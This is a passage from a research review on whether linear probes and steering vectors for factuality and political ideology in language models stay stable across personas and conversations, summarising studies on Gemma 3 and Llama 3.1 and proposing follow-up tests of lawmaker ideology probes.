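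The same direction might also help with one task but not another. We can't tell from Zhang's voting results whether vote choice depends on ideology represented along a different direction or on other information.

### Personas and conversations

A fixed probe is useful for monitoring only if its direction still represents the same concept when the context changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers, then applied it at different points in prewritten conversations.

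The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but could reverse for questions about the topic of the conversation. After a role play in which the model claimed spiritual powers, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect, which suggests that the role the model plays matters more than the topic. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version.

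Steering was also unstable, and in some cases the same intervention had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The study doesn't include political directions, but its results are a reason to test whether a lawmaker probe still works after a long political argument.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) studied political roles in eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and compared its activations for 9,493 common words between the two roles. For each role, they used pairs of opposite words to build a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction.

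In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, how close a word was to "liberal" or "conservative" was almost unrelated to how close it was to "good" (r = 0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were closer to "good" (r = 0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" with the conservative persona (r = 0.79). The relationships among 33 such directions changed similarly across the eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84.

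These changes also affected steering. The researchers pushed activations along one direction and measured the effect on ratings along another, such as whether a word was more "good" or "bad". Differences in geometry between personas predicted differences in these side effects (r = 0.69). A vector that changes only ideology in one context may therefore also change moral judgements in another.

Probes for truth and morality that were trained without a persona still worked on uncontroversial statements when the model was given a liberal or conservative persona, but their results on political statements changed. Depending on the probe, the median probability of "acceptable" for actions that conservatives typically endorse was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. The probes were the same in both conditions, so the activations must have changed.

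Kozlowski and colleagues rebuilt the liberal–conservative direction for each persona and didn't test a fixed probe on lawmakers. A fixed probe could still rank lawmakers correctly, because liberals and conservatives largely agree about which senators are liberal. A researcher could test this by running Kim and colleagues' 552 prompts under both personas and applying the original probe weights. If the average reading shifted but the order within each party stayed the same, a user could correct the offset for each persona. If the order also changed, readings from different personas would not be comparable.

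Researchers should repeat the same experiment after several turns of political conversation, with the lawmakers' names unchanged. They should include models larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones Kim and colleagues used, since the factuality readings were least stable in the largest Gemma model.
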